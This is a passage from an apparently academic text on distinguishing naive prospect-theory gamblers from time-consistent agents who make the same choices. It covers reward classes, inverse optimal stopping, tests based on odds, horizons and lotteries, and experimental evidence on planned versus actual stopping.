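In this utility, the third dollar of winnings adds 10, but the second adds only 9. Every final-winnings utility that fits this record needs a similar increase, because the gambler stays when he is $2 up and then leaves in the next round with either $1 or $3. That is only worth doing if the average of g(1) and g(3) exceeds g(2), so a utility that is concave over gains, like C's, can't fit the record. We can still explain the record without inconsistency, but we have to suppose that the gambler values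 his third dollar of winnings more than his second.

### Four classes of reward

How much a successful imitation tells us depends on which rewards we were prepared to accept. There are four useful classes, and each contains the ones below it:

1. **Position rewards** can depend on the position, or on the whole history of wins and losses.
2. **Per-round rewards** combine a fixed reward b for every round played with a final-winnings utility.
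3. **Final-winnings utilities** depend only on the money the gambler leaves with.
4. **Increasing final-winnings utilities** must also give more money a higher value.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a similar division. *DO-IQS* (2025), a method for inferring rewards from stopping decisions, has a continuation gain, which the agent collects for each period he waits, and a stopping gain, which he collects when he stops. Per-round rewards are the case where the continuation gain is constant and the stopping gain depends only on money, with no discounting. Position rewards don't need a separate continuation gain, because we can get the same choices by subtracting from the stopping gain whatever position rewards the gambler could have expected to collect by playing on until closing time.

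The agent gets a fixed reward for playing because people may simply like gambling. Barberis suspects that this enjoyment matters at least as much in casinos as prospect theory does. The reward also allows a cautious man to gamble. Suppose he values winnings of $1 and $2 at 1 and 1.4, and losses of $1 and $2 at −1.1 and −2.4. This utility is concave throughout, so without the reward he would never enter a fair casino. But if he enjoys each round at 0.2, entering is worth 0.2. He leaves after a win, because leaving is worth 1 and playing 0.9, and stays after a loss, because leaving is worth −1.1 and playing −1. His record is therefore identical to N's and C's.

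We can't tell a man who enjoys playing from a man with an unusual taste for money in a single casino. When a gambler makes a fair bet of size h, the average of his squared winnings goes up by h². A plan that gives him n more rounds on average therefore raises that average by nh². So giving him b units of utility for each round has the same effect on all his choices as adding bx²/h² to his utility for finishing with x. For the cautious man, this means adding 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 to his values for winning $1, winning $2, losing $1 and losing $2. The new values are 1.2, 2.2, −0.9 and −1.6, which satisfy the three inequalities for imitating N.

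The same is true at unfair odds, but the conversion is different. Average winnings fall by a fixed amount each round, so a reward for playing has the same effect as a reward for each dollar lost. We can then make the utility increasing by adding the power of (1 − p)/p described earlier.

It follows that in any one casino with a fixed stake, fixed odds and a closing time, the three narrower classes can explain the same records. Only position rewards can explain more. When the observer sees several casinos, the narrower classes can explain different records, because the term bx²/h² changes with the stake and the right correction for unfair odds changes with the odds. Even then, if all the bets are fair, requiring utility to increase with money doesn't reduce the set of records that can be explained, since we can add a large enough multiple of x.

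Position rewards, unlike the others, can explain a gambler who leaves when he is $1 up after one round but, on another evening, plays on when he is $1 up after three. This makes no sense if he has a final-winnings utility, because any plan that attracted him with few rounds left was also available with more rounds left. He could have followed it and gone home early. For the same reason, a naive prospect-theory gambler could not produce this record either, so finding that a gambler never does this is no evidence that he is time-consistent.

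A computer can check whether a final-winnings utility can explain a given record by testing whether a set of linear inequalities in the utility's values has a solution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a similar test for an agent who gathers information until he decides to stop and act. The analyst sees his final actions in at least two environments with different stopping costs, but not what he observed or how long he took. The data are consistent with an optimal agent if and only if a set of linear inequalities in the stopping costs has a solution, and any solution gives stopping costs that explain the data.

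### Inverse optimal stopping

Economists have also studied how to make a given stopping rule optimal, as a problem of designing payments. In *Optimal Stopping with Private Information*, Kruse and Strack (2015) consider an agent who decides when to stop, for example when to accept a job or enter a market, and who knows things that the designer of the payments doesn't. The designer can only add a payment that depends on when the agent stops. Kruse and Strack ask which stopping rules the designer can make optimal this way.

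The answer depends on a single-crossing condition, which requires the expected gain from waiting a little longer to fall as the state rises. For a gambler, the state is his winnings, so another bet must become less attractive as he gets further ahead. Kruse and Strack prove that, under a dynamic version of this condition, a suitable payment exists if and only if the rule is a cut-off rule. Under a cut-off rule, the gambler leaves once his winnings reach some threshold, which can change from round to round.

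The naive gambler's play in the five-round example is a cut-off rule. He never leaves before the third round is over, and then leaves if he is at least $1 up, or at least level a round later. So a man with a suitable utility should need only a payment for time to make the same choices. Take the utility

u(x) = 100x − x³,

which increases over the whole range from −$5 to $5. On average, another $1 bet changes it by −3x, which is positive when he is behind and falls steadily as he wins. Now pay him nothing for leaving within the first two rounds, 7 for leaving after three or four, and 6 for leaving after five. Backward induction gives exactly the naive gambler's play. The first dollar of winnings is worth 99, so a bonus of about seven cents for staying three rounds is enough to imitate him, with a penny off for staying to the end.

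But no payment of this kind could make the same man follow the naive gambler's *plan*, which is to leave after losing the first round and stay after winning it. The payment depends only on time, so it is the same in both cases, and his utility always makes playing on more attractive when he is behind than when he is ahead. If single crossing holds in this direction, we can pay a time-consistent agent to do what the naive gambler does, but not to follow the naive gambler's plan.

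The condition is quite demanding, and C's utility doesn't meet it. The average effect of another $1 bet on C is +0.351 when he is $1 down, −0.1 when he is level and −0.293 when he is $1 up, but it rises to −0.048 when he is $2 up. A designer using only time payments therefore can't rely on the theorem for C, although C needs no payment to copy N in two rounds.

Later work extends the idea to other rules and uses. *Mechanism Design for Stopping Problems with Two Actions* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for implementing every rule with both an upper and a lower threshold, along with formulas for the payments. *Distribution-constrained maximum stopping of maximum type* (2026) uses a time payment in its proof, which adds to the reward a function of the stopping time that makes stopping at a given barrier optimal in an ordinary unconstrained problem. The proof then checks optimality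 in discrete time and extends the result to continuous time.

### Theorems about agents who foresee their own behaviour

Several theorems match a time-inconsistent agent with a time-consistent one who makes the same choices, but most of them are about sophisticated agents, and gambler N is naive.

The broadest result comes from *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (Björk, Khapko and Murgoci, 2016). Björk and colleagues treat a sophisticated person as a series of players, one for each moment, whose actions form an equilibrium when none of them wants to deviate. They prove that for every problem in their framework, there is an ordinary time-consistent problem whose optimal action and value match those of the equilibrium. They construct it by treating the terms that make the original problem inconsistent as an extra reward that accrues over time.

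They also point out that the theorem has little practical use, because one has to know the equilibrium to write down the extra reward. The 1 − εt construction has the same weakness, since it too takes the behaviour as given and fits a reward to it.

The theorem won't produce an imitator for N because N's play isn't an equilibrium. A sophisticated gambler with N's tastes would foresee leaving after a win and playing on after a loss. At the entrance, that prospect is worth −0.268 to him, so he would stay out. A time-consistent agent built to match him would also stay out, so it would differ from N at the first choice. This difference is common. In Barberis's five-round casino, the naive gambler enters for 1,813 of the parameter combinations, while the sophisticated gambler who can't commit to a plan enters for only 753.

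N could learn from experience to behave like his sophisticated counterpart. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) let a naive agent observe what he actually did, assume that he will do it again, and choose again. They show that he behaves like a sophisticated agent after at most T − 1 repetitions in a T-round problem. In the two-round casino, N needs only one repetition, after which he stays at home.

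Even for sophisticated agents, we need to ask what exactly a theorem matches. Harris and Laibson (2012), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, study a consumer who values the present instant more than the future, discounting everything later by an extra factor β. They find a time-consistent consumer who has the same value function, meaning that at every level of wealth the two can expect the same lifetime value. But the two don't spend the same amount. When neither is short of cash, the time-consistent consumer spends a fraction

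ψ = (ρ − (1 − β))/ρ

of what the impatient one does, where ρ measures aversion to risk. With β = 2/3 and ρ = 3/4, values the authors use in an illustration, she spends only five-ninths as much. An observer with access to their spending could tell them apart at once. Harris and Laibson say explicitly that the two are not observationally equivalent. They want the match because it lets them use the mathematics of ordinary optimisation to prove that the impatient consumer's equilibrium exists and is unique.

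In other models the choices do match, and the match can completely hide part of the agent's preferences. *Time-inconsistent consumption-investment problems in incomplete markets under general discount functions* (2019) links a sophisticated investor's equilibrium to the solution of a time-consistent problem. The time-consistent problem leaves out one of the coefficients that define the investor's original problem. A pattern of spending and investing that is an equilibrium for one value of that coefficient is an equilibrium for every value, so watching the investor could never reveal the coefficient.

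One result does cover naive agents, although it concerns delay rather than gambling. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) consider someone who decides each period whether to complete a task that has a deadline. The net benefit of completing it varies at random, with the same distribution each period. They show that if he hasn't yet done the task, the chance that he does it now rises as the deadline approaches. Conversely, if this chance never falls in the data, then for any degree of present bias, some distribution of benefits explains the data.

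So an analyst who is free to choose the distribution can always explain the delays without present bias. Heidhues and Strack conclude that an analyst can't rule out time consistency without assuming a particular form for the distribution, even if the analyst knows how the person discounts the long run. Observing how much the person values the chance to continue would narrow the range of explanations, but a record of completed tasks doesn't contain this information about his expectations.

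## Testing the imitation on other odds, other bets and other horizons

We picked gambler C because he makes the same choices as gambler N in a two-round casino with a fair coin. A harder test is to keep C's reward the same, change the casino, and see whether their choices still match.

A good fit is stronger evidence when the reward has fewer adjustable numbers. Three adjustable numbers will usually fit three observations, so a good fit only starts to count as evidence with the fourth. A longer evening or a bigger stake makes new amounts of money reachable, and a final-winnings utility can give each of them a new value. Changing the odds or shortening the evening is a more useful test because it gives us new predictions without any new numbers to adjust. Theorems on inferring rewards from several environments rely on the same idea.

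### Changing the odds

Suppose each bet still wins or loses $1, but the chance of winning is p. Each of N's choices switches at some value of p:

- After a win, leaving is worth 1 and playing on is worth 1.932 × w(p). He plays on when w(p) is above 0.518, which means p is above 0.827.
- After a loss, λ again cancels, and he plays on when w(1 − p) is below 0.518, which means p is above 0.173.
- At the entrance, his best plan near the switching point is still to leave after a loss and play on after a win. It is worth 1.932 × w(p²) − 1.2 × w(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.420.

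The table compares these switching points with those of two time-consistent agents. In each case the gambler enters or plays on when p is above the number shown.

| Choice | Gambler N | Gambler C | The imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a two-round casino | 0.420 | 0.472 | 0.420 |
| Playing on after a win | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.827 |
| Playing on after a loss | 0.173 | 0.293 | 0.173 |
| Entering a one-round casino | 0.590 | 0.545 | 0.507 |

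C fails the test. If the chance of winning is 45%, N enters and C stays at home. If it is 75%, both enter, but after a win N leaves and C plays on. An observer might have to wait a long time to see odds like these, though. A bet on red wins 48.6% of the time on a roulette wheel with one zero and 47.4% on a wheel with two, and N and C would make the same choices at both.

Losing C doesn't cost the time-consistent explanation much, because another agent can take his place. The imitator has this final-winnings utility:

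| Final winnings | −$2 | −$1 | $0 | $1 | $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −1.245 | −1.030 | 0 | 1 | 1.209 |

We find these values by fixing g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1 and solving one equation for each of N's switching points. At p = 0.827, the agent must be indifferent between leaving with $1 and playing for $2, so g(2) = 1/0.827. At p = 0.420, he must be indifferent about entering. If he enters, he wins and leaves with probability p, and loses twice with probability (1 − p)², so p + (1 − p)² × g(−2) = 0. The switch after a loss then gives g(−1) = 0.827 × g(−2).

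The imitator matches N at every value of p in the two-round casino, and he always prefers more money to less. The match is unsurprising, because we adjusted three numbers to fit three switching points. Two numbers would have been enough, because N's switching points after a win and after a loss add up to 1 (0.173 and 0.827). The imitator belongs to the same family as C, with α = 0.274 and λ = 1.03. An observer who varied only the odds could therefore mistake N, who values the second dollar almost as much as the first, for someone who values it far less.

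In an ordinary casino, the observer wouldn't see all three switching points. N doesn't enter when p is below 0.420, so the observer can't see what he would do after a loss when p is 0.173. One solution is to give the two rounds different odds. If the first bet wins 70% of the time, N and the imitator both accept it whatever comes next, and the observer can then vary the odds of the second.

### Changing the number of rounds

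In a one-round casino, N enters when w(p) exceeds 1.2 × w(1 − p). With δ = 0.5, the ratio of the weights is the square root of p/(1 − p), so he enters when p/(1 − p) is above 1.44, or p above 0.590. The imitator enters when p is above 1.03 × (1 − p), or p above 0.507. If the chance of winning is 55%, the imitator takes the bet and N turns it down.

N will enter the two-round casino at poor odds because he can plan for an unlikely win of $2 and overweights its probability. The imitator lacks this reason, so he will enter at the same odds only if a loss of $1 bothers him only slightly more than a win of $1 pleases him. If so, he has no reason to refuse a single bet in his favour.

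No other utility over final winnings can do better, because the first three switching points already fix every value, so one extra casino is enough to rule out the whole class. But real people waver when a choice is close, so an experimenter would need many observations to tell 0.507 from 0.590.

Could the gambler simply enjoy playing? Suppose he also gets a fixed reward b for each round. We now have four numbers to adjust and four switching points, and there is a solution:

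b = 0.934, g(−2) = −5.63, g(−1) = −3.72, g(1) = 1, g(2) = 0.08.

This agent matches N in both casinos, but he would much rather go home with $1 than with $2. Because the solution is unique, no other agent in the class matches N in both casinos, so requiring that more money be better rules out the whole class.

This argument depends on seeing the switch after a loss, because without it the choices also fit a much more sensible person. Suppose he gets 0.1 of enjoyment from each round and values the four outcomes, from −$2 to $2, at −1.715, −1.684, 1 and 1.088. He enters both casinos at the same odds as N and makes the same choice after a win. They differ only after a loss. Once he has lost $1, he plays on at any odds, because losing another dollar lowers his value by only 0.031 and the round itself is worth 0.1. To tell him from N, we can offer a first bet that wins 70% of the time and a second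 that wins 10% of the time. If the first bet loses, N leaves and this man stays.

Position rewards, which can depend on the round as well as the money, take a little longer to fail. Here they also have four adjustable numbers and can fit all four switching points. The agent gets 1 for leaving $1 up after one round and −1.44 for leaving $1 down. After two rounds he gets 1.007 for being $2 up, 0.966 for breaking even and −1.944 for being $2 down. More money is better at any given time, although breaking even after two rounds is, strangely, almost as good as being $2 up.

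A fifth observation distinguishes this agent from N as well. If the second bet is fair and the odds of the first vary, N enters when his chance of winning the first bet is above 0.388, but this agent enters when it is above 0.328. Letting the reward depend on the order of wins and losses wouldn't remove the difference, because this agent leaves after a win at these odds, so he can break even after two bets only by losing and then winning. An analyst could still keep the time-consistent explanation by letting the reward change with the odds, but without a fixed reward the explanation couldn't be tested.

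### What people do with one bet and with many

In one experiment, Heimer and colleagues offered some participants a single fair bet of 50 cents and others a sequence of up to 26 such bets, which they could leave at any time. The share who took the first bet was at least 20 percentage points lower among those offered only one.

Prospect theory predicts a gap like this, since N refuses a single fair bet but enters for two rounds. C does the same, because a single fair bet is worth −0.1 to him and two rounds are worth +0.076. Someone who likes playing also has more to look forward to in 26 rounds than in one. The gap is evidence against an agent with a concave utility who cares only about money, because he would refuse both offers, but we can't use it to tell N from C unless the odds vary too.

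Some participants fit neither description. When the researchers stopped presenting the stake as money the participant had already received, 24% still took the single fair bet, which N and C would both have refused.

A similar difficulty arises in *Eliciting Stopping Times* (Ebert and Voigt, 2023), whose experiment closely resembles Barberis's five-round casino. It gave people £1.50 and let them plan when to take a fair bet of 25p, up to five times. Almost all planned to take it often, although a prospect-theory gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates wouldn't enter a casino with fewer than about 25 rounds. These people may have been less loss averse than the median or weighted probabilities more strongly, as N does, or they may have enjoyed the game.

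Lopsided bets offer another way to vary the horizon. Consider a fair bet that usually wins a little and occasionally loses a lot. Ebert and Köster (2025), in *On Taking a Skewed Risk More Than Once*, show that a prospect-theory gambler may refuse such a bet when he can take it only once or a few times, but accept it when he can take it often enough and plans to stop at the first loss. They derive a simple rule for a gambler who isn't loss averse and whose weighting function gives a fixed bonus to the best and worst outcomes. He accepts if

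p < T/(T + 1),

where p is the chance of winning each bet and T is the number of rounds. If the bet wins 90% of the time, he needs at least ten rounds. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function the rule is less generous, and some gamblers refuse very lopsided bets however many rounds they can have.

A time-consistent agent can also refuse to play a bet once but agree to play it many times, so one such reversal proves little. The experimenter can make the test harder by choosing bets that lead to the same final amounts as the even bets, because the analyst has already committed to utilities for those amounts.

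### Offering the whole evening as one lottery

All these tests require careful measurement of switching points. A simpler one takes a single yes-or-no question.

In the fair two-round casino, N's play gives him a 1/2 chance of winning $1, a 1/4 chance of breaking even and a 1/4 chance of losing $2. Suppose a free lottery ticket offers the same chances. Any agent with a final-winnings utility who enters the casino and plays as N does must also accept the ticket, because it is worth exactly as much to him as the casino.

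C values both at +0.076, so he takes the ticket. N values the ticket at −0.268, so he refuses it, even though it is the same gamble he ends up taking whenever he visits the casino. He enters the casino because he expects to play differently.

This test doesn't require fitting a utility, and no choice of utility changes its result. It also works in casinos with more rounds. Barberis's main five-round gambler would refuse a ticket with the same chances of each final outcome as his own evening of gambling, since he values it at −0.710. A time-consistent agent who copies his choices and whose utility depends on final winnings would have to accept the ticket.

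A taste for playing does get around it. The cautious man from earlier values the enjoyment of each round at 0.2, a loss of $2 at −2.4, a loss of $1 at −1.1, a gain of $1 at 1 and a gain of $2 at 1.4. The casino's wins and losses are worth −0.1 to him on average, but he plays an average of 1.5 rounds, which adds 0.3 for enjoyment, so he enters. The ticket offers the same chances of winning and losing money without the enjoyment, so he refuses it, as N does. If he enjoys the draw as much as a round in the casino, the ticket is worth 0.1 to him and he accepts it.

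The experimenter therefore needs to know what the gambler enjoys. Barberis distinguishes the social pleasure of going to a casino with friends from the suspense of waiting for a bet to play out, an idea he credits to the economist John Conlisk. To keep the suspense, an attendant could toss the coins one at a time while the gambler watched, and stop where N would have stopped. A man who gambles for the suspense should accept this arrangement. N should still refuse it, but so could a man who enjoys making the decisions himself.

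We can avoid the problem by offering a choice between two tickets. The first has the chances produced by N's play, and the second has the chances he planned when he entered: a 1/4 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of breaking even and a 1/2 chance of losing $1. N prefers the second ticket, which he values at +0.093. A time-consistent agent who plays like N can't prefer it, because he could have followed that plan in the casino and chose not to. Enjoyment makes no difference, since both ways of playing take 1.5 rounds on average and each ticket involves one draw. The cautious man, for example, values the first ticket at −0.1 and the second at −0.2 before any enjoyment, so he picks the first, which matches his play.

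Heimer and colleagues ran a test close to this one. They created two single gambles, one with the positive skew of the strategies people had chosen in advance and one with the negative skew of what people actually did. A separate group then chose between these gambles and a guaranteed payment, and overwhelmingly chose the positively skewed gamble. We would expect this if people dislike the gambles that their own play produces, but the people choosing were not the ones who had played. A proper test would offer each gambler a ticket based on his own record.

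There is also a lot of evidence from outside the laboratory that people like skewness in single bets. *Skewness Preferences* (2024) uses 4,450,585 online poker decisions between a safe option and a risk with two outcomes. It finds that players strongly preferred skewness and that this preference is inconsistent with expected utility. The preference was strongest among experienced players and unsuccessful ones.

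Raising the stakes can also reveal whether a gambler plays for fun. If every bet is for $100 instead of $1, N's values are all multiplied by the same number, so he makes the same choices. A gambler with concave utility who plays for fun gets the same enjoyment but takes a much larger risk, so he won't play if the stake is high enough. This test can't distinguish N from C, whose choices don't depend on the stake either.

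### Making the game worse

If a naive gambler in Ebert and Strack's continuous setting never stops, we might try to tell him apart from his time-consistent imitator by making the odds steadily worse. They prove that this should work for a wide range of expected-utility maximisers.

Their Proposition 1 applies at any level of wealth x where the agent's utility is "of exponential growth". This means that we can draw an exponential curve that touches the utility at x and is nowhere below it. Suppose the curve grows at a rate a, and the gambler's wealth drifts down by m per unit of time with variance σ². The average change in the height of the curve as he plays has the same sign as

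½a²σ² − am,

which is negative when m is greater than aσ²/2. If he carries on playing, the average height of the curve falls. His utility is never above the curve, so his expected utility must end up below what he would get by stopping now. He therefore stops.

Suppose that a = 0.1 per dollar and the standard deviation is $5 per minute. The agent then stops if he expects to lose more than $1.25 a minute. Even an agent who is extremely fond of risk can have such a limit. Ebert and Strack note that all power and exponential utilities, concave or convex, are of exponential growth everywhere. C's utility joins two power functions and meets this condition everywhere except at zero, where its slope is infinite.

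An expected-utility maximiser would never stop gambling only if his utility had a kink at whatever level of wealth he currently held, so that a tiny gain always mattered more than a tiny loss. No fixed increasing utility function can have kinks at almost every level of wealth. The kink could move with his wealth, but Ebert and Strack regard this as even less realistic than prospect theory, because he would then be extremely keen on every small risk, including the negatively skewed ones that a prospect-theory gambler avoids.

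A taste for playing also has a limit. Suppose a man values money in proportion to its amount and would pay c for each minute of play. If he plays for τ minutes on average and expects to lose m a minute, his net benefit is (c − m)τ. Once m exceeds c, any plan that involves playing has a negative net benefit, so he stops. If his utility for money is concave, and c is the dollar value of a minute of play at his current wealth, he stops at the same m or a lower one. The calculation assumes that each extra dollar lost continues to matter. If further losses stopped hurting him beyond some point, a small pleasure enjoyed for long enough could make up for his losses.

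Barberis's casino is a poor setting for this test, because even a naive gambler leaves it. Ebert and Strack keep the finite number of rounds and change only the bet, replacing the fair coin with a bet that wins with probability 1/37, like one on a single number in French roulette. A gambler with preferences that match Tversky and Kahneman's estimates then never stops, whatever the number of rounds.

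He takes the bet because he overweights the small chance of winning. If he stakes $1, he wins $35 with probability 1/37, and on average he loses 2.7 cents. He gives the win a weight of 0.095 instead of 0.027, so the chance of winning is worth 2.18 to him and the chance of losing is worth −2.02. This means that even in the last round, he has a positively skewed bet that he likes.

Unlike the gambler in the continuous setting, he won't accept just any odds. He would refuse this bet if the prize were below about $32, he was level and he had no other bets to come. Ebert and Strack also find that he never stops if he can play even bets forever and vary his stake. They accept that their result may not apply when bets are large and fairly symmetric, and give the example of blackjack at $10,000 a hand.

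### An experiment with losing assets

Real people do stop. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey (2024), in *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model*, asked 158 people at the University of Cologne to choose when to sell each of six assets. Each asset started at 100 Taler, a laboratory currency worth ten cents a unit. Participants could hold an asset for up to ten seconds, and its price moved randomly every tenth of a second. One asset was fair, and the other five lost between 1 and 20 Taler a second on average.

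Participants could sell at once or set an upper and a lower limit. When the price reached a limit, they could sell or move the limits and continue, and they could pause at any time. Before each decision, they learned the average change in the price and saw 13 examples of how it might move, so they had little reason to hold a losing asset in the belief that it would make money. Each participant was paid for one of the six decisions, chosen at random.

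| Average change per second (Taler) | Sold at once | Held to the end | Average time held (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 19.0% | 6.31 |
| −1 | 9.5% | 8.9% | 5.03 |
| −3 | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.77 |
| −5 | 22.2% | 5.1% | 2.99 |
| −10 | 27.2% | 3.8% | 2.04 |
| −20 | 41.1% | 1.3% | 0.74 |

An expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility would have sold all six assets immediately. A naive gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates would have held all six to the end, and Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey confirm numerically that the ten-second limit doesn't change this. Very few people did either. About 94% started with the fair asset, but 81% had sold it before time ran out. As the average loss grew, more people sold immediately and the rest tended to sell sooner.

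This is strong evidence against the prediction that naive gamblers never stop. Barberis's gamblers run out of skewed bets, but that can't explain this result, because the price moved in small steps and participants could set new limits at any moment. Even when time was nearly up, they could still arrange a likely small loss and an unlikely larger gain.

The participants may still have been time-inconsistent. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey explain the results with salience theory, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that differ sharply from what they would have if they stopped. Their gambler is naive and changes his plans, much like N. But the theory caps the extra weight, so they can compare him with an expected-utility maximiser who has exponential utility. They then use Ebert and Strack's Proposition 1 to show that the gambler refuses any asset that loses money fast enough.

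A gambler who stays at any odds can't be an expected-utility maximiser of the usual kind, but one who leaves when the odds get bad could be either naive or time-consistent. Since real people leave, worsening the odds is less useful for telling the two types apart than the theory suggests.

Enjoyment of watching the price move could also account for some of the results. Even when the asset lost 20 Taler a second, 59% of participants started with it. Based on the average selling price, those who started lost about 29 Taler each, or €2.93. They had a one-in-six chance of being paid for that decision, so the expected cost was about 49 cents. Someone might well pay that out of curiosity. If people differ in how much they enjoy watching, we would also expect fewer of them to start as the losses grow.

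Enjoyment explains less well what the same people did with ordinary lotteries. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey gave each participant 12 choices between a two-outcome lottery and its average value for certain. In one set every lottery averaged €30, and in another €50. Within each set, the lotteries had the same variance but different skewness. People tended to accept a lottery if its skew was positive enough and refuse it if its skew was negative. A utility function that changes from concave to convex at the right point could explain this at one level of money. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey argue that it can't do so at several levels, because the point where the curve changes would have to move with the amounts. An analyst could add another bend for each new level, but each bend would use another adjustable number.

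The people who favoured positively skewed lotteries were also more likely to choose positively skewed strategies when selling assets. This suggests that a single attitude to risk lies behind both choices, since the link would be a coincidence if they held the assets only because they enjoyed watching them. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey concede that they can't prove this attitude is salience.

The limits that participants set partly reveal their plans. Among those who didn't sell at once, 65% of the initial strategies had the lower limit closer to the current price than the upper one. Prices later fell through the initial lower limit without a sale in 35% of cases, and rose through the upper limit without a sale in only 12%. 93% of participants changed their limits at least once. This looks very much like N, who plans to stop after a small loss and then carries on, but a time-consistent person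 might also have planned to move his limits as time ran out, because the limits weren't binding and a participant with three seconds left faced a different problem from the one he had faced with ten.

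## Comparing what gamblers plan with what they do

Gambler N and gambler C make the same choices in the fair two-round casino, but at the entrance they would state opposite plans. An observer can therefore tell them apart by asking what they intend to do, without changing the odds, the stake or the number of rounds.

| Gambler | Plan after a win | Play after a win | Plan after a loss | Play after a loss |
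|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Play on | Leave | Leave | Play on |
| C | Leave | Leave | Play on | Play on |

### Why the same rewards can't explain N's plan and N's play

Suppose we try to explain both of N's rows with one final-winnings utility g, where g(0) = 0. N's plan is worth ¼g(2) + ½g(−1). If it is the agent's best plan, it must be at least as good as playing one round and leaving, which is worth ½g(1) + ½g(−1). It must also be at least as good as playing both rounds whatever happens, which is worth ¼g(2) + ¼g(−2). These comparisons give

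g(1) ≤ g(2)/2 and g(−1) ≥ g(−2)/2.

But N's play, as before, requires

g(1) ≥ g(2)/2 and g(−1) ≤ g(−2)/2.

All four inequalities hold only if g(1) = g(2)/2 and g(−1) = g(−2)/2, so the agent must be indifferent between playing and leaving at both later positions. An agent who values every dollar equally is indifferent in this way, so any plan and any later action would be consistent with his preferences. We can distinguish him from N by paying a cent for leaving after a win. He would then plan to leave and would leave, while N would still plan to play on but would leave, because N is not close to indifferent either when planning or when acting.

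Even with rewards for each round played or for reaching a particular position, a time-consistent agent can't strictly plan to do one thing after a win and then strictly prefer the other when he gets there. At the entrance, his comparison between leaving after a win and playing on is the one he will make after the win, multiplied by the one-half chance of winning. The added rewards change both comparisons in the same proportion, so both still favor the same choice.

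If a gambler departs from their plan, that is evidence against C. We learn less if they follow it, because some naive gamblers, such as the one with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, weight probabilities and still do what they planned. So following the plan doesn't show that a gambler uses true probabilities.

### What if his tastes change?

All this assumes the gambler wants the same things when he plans and when he plays. But he might be tired by the second round, or discover that he enjoys the game more than he expected. A time-consistent agent would also change his mind if he learned something his plan hadn't taken into account.

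Strack and Taubinsky work out how much a time-consistent agent can change his mind. In their model, an analyst sees how a person ranks a finite set of options at time 0 and how often he holds each possible ranking at time 1. In between, the person learns a state ω, which the analyst never sees. The state has probability f_ω and represents his mood or anything else that affects his tastes. A time-consistent expected-utility maximiser has a utility u_ω(x) for each option x in each state. He ranks options at time 0 by their average utility, Σ f_ω u_ω(x), and at time 1 by their utility in the state he has learned, u_ω(x).

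With two options, the result takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose he prefers x to y at time 0, but at time 1 still prefers x only with probability q. Let his preference for x have strength D when he has it, and let his preference for y have strength 1 the rest of the time. At time 0, the average advantage of x is

qD − (1 − q),

which is positive whenever D > (1 − q)/q. If q is above zero, some D is always large enough, so a time-consistent agent could produce the data. If q is zero, y is better in every state, and no average can favour x. The data therefore rule out time consistency only if he reverses his ranking every time.

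Strack and Taubinsky illustrate this with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead but only 20% did so on the day. Time-consistent people could produce this result, though psychologists often cite it as a clear case of inconsistency. Suppose people feel gorged 20% of the time and then prefer the healthy snack by 5 units, and otherwise prefer the unhealthy one by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how he will feel should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know and the rest do, about 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% on the day, and everyone who switches moves to the unhealthy snack.

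The result extends to longer lists of options if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and become less attractive the further they are from the person's favourite in either direction. A gambler's preferences over how much to lose before stopping could be single-peaked. For such preferences, Strack and Taubinsky show that only a pair of options whose ranking always reverses can rule out time consistency. This assumes that the analyst sees the full ranking at time 0. If some comparisons are missing, a cycle of preferences running through both dates can also rule out time consistency.

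Without single-peakedness, the data can contradict time consistency even when no pair of options always reverses. In one such example with six options, the person prefers an even lottery over three of the options to an even lottery over the other three at time 0, but would always prefer the opposite at time 1.

Measuring the inconsistency is harder still. In another example, a worker divides a task equally between two dates, but later assigns an average of 45% of it to the first date. Economists would usually use this change to estimate β, a number that equals 1 for a time-consistent worker and is lower for one who puts extra weight on the present. With the same data and the same known cost of effort, β can be anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the analyst assumes the worker learned and when. That range runs from extreme impatience to caring far more about the future than the present.

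### How the objection applies to gamblers

Unlike a choice of snack, a gambler's plan covers what he will do if he wins or loses, so the result of the toss can't be the surprise that changed his mind. Strack and Taubinsky note that when the analyst sees the states and asks for a strategy covering each one, the data are much richer than ordinary data on revisions, and consistency is a much more demanding requirement. With gamblers, only tastes and information that the plan leaves out can still vary without the analyst seeing it.

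Losing may make a gambler angry, and anger may make him play on. If he knows this about himself, he'll plan to play on after a loss. If he doesn't, his expectations are wrong, so he isn't the time-consistent agent of the theorem, who knows how likely each state is. A record in which he always reverses his plan would therefore rule out C, but it wouldn't prove that he weights probabilities, because he might have failed to predict his own anger.

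In N's record, he reverses his plan every time. Suppose that on 100 evenings he says he will play on after a win, wins the first bet and goes home. This doesn't prove that he would never stick to his plan, but we can say with 95% confidence that the chance he sticks to it is at most about 3%. To produce this record, a time-consistent agent would need a rare mood in which he wanted to play on at least 30 times as strongly as he usually wanted to leave. He would also need another rare mood, after losses, in which he wanted to leave just as strongly. Ordinary variation in how much he enjoys playing wouldn't be enough, since more enjoyment makes playing on more attractive after both wins and losses.

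The evenings we need for this test are also the ones most likely to teach N that he doesn't keep his plans. After breaking the same plan 20 times, he may stop believing in it and stay at home. We could keep collecting his plans only if he learned nothing from breaking them.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by observing many people once each. But then some people revise their plans and others don't. Suppose 100 gamblers plan to leave after a loss, all of them lose, and 80 play on. If we treat them as alike, we can explain the data with a time-consistent gambler who wants to play on 80% of the time and wants to leave the other 20%, but more than four times as strongly as they otherwise want to play on. Allowing for differences between people doesn't solve this, because Strack and Taubinsky show that if no ranking always reverses, a population of identical time-consistent people could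 still have produced the data.

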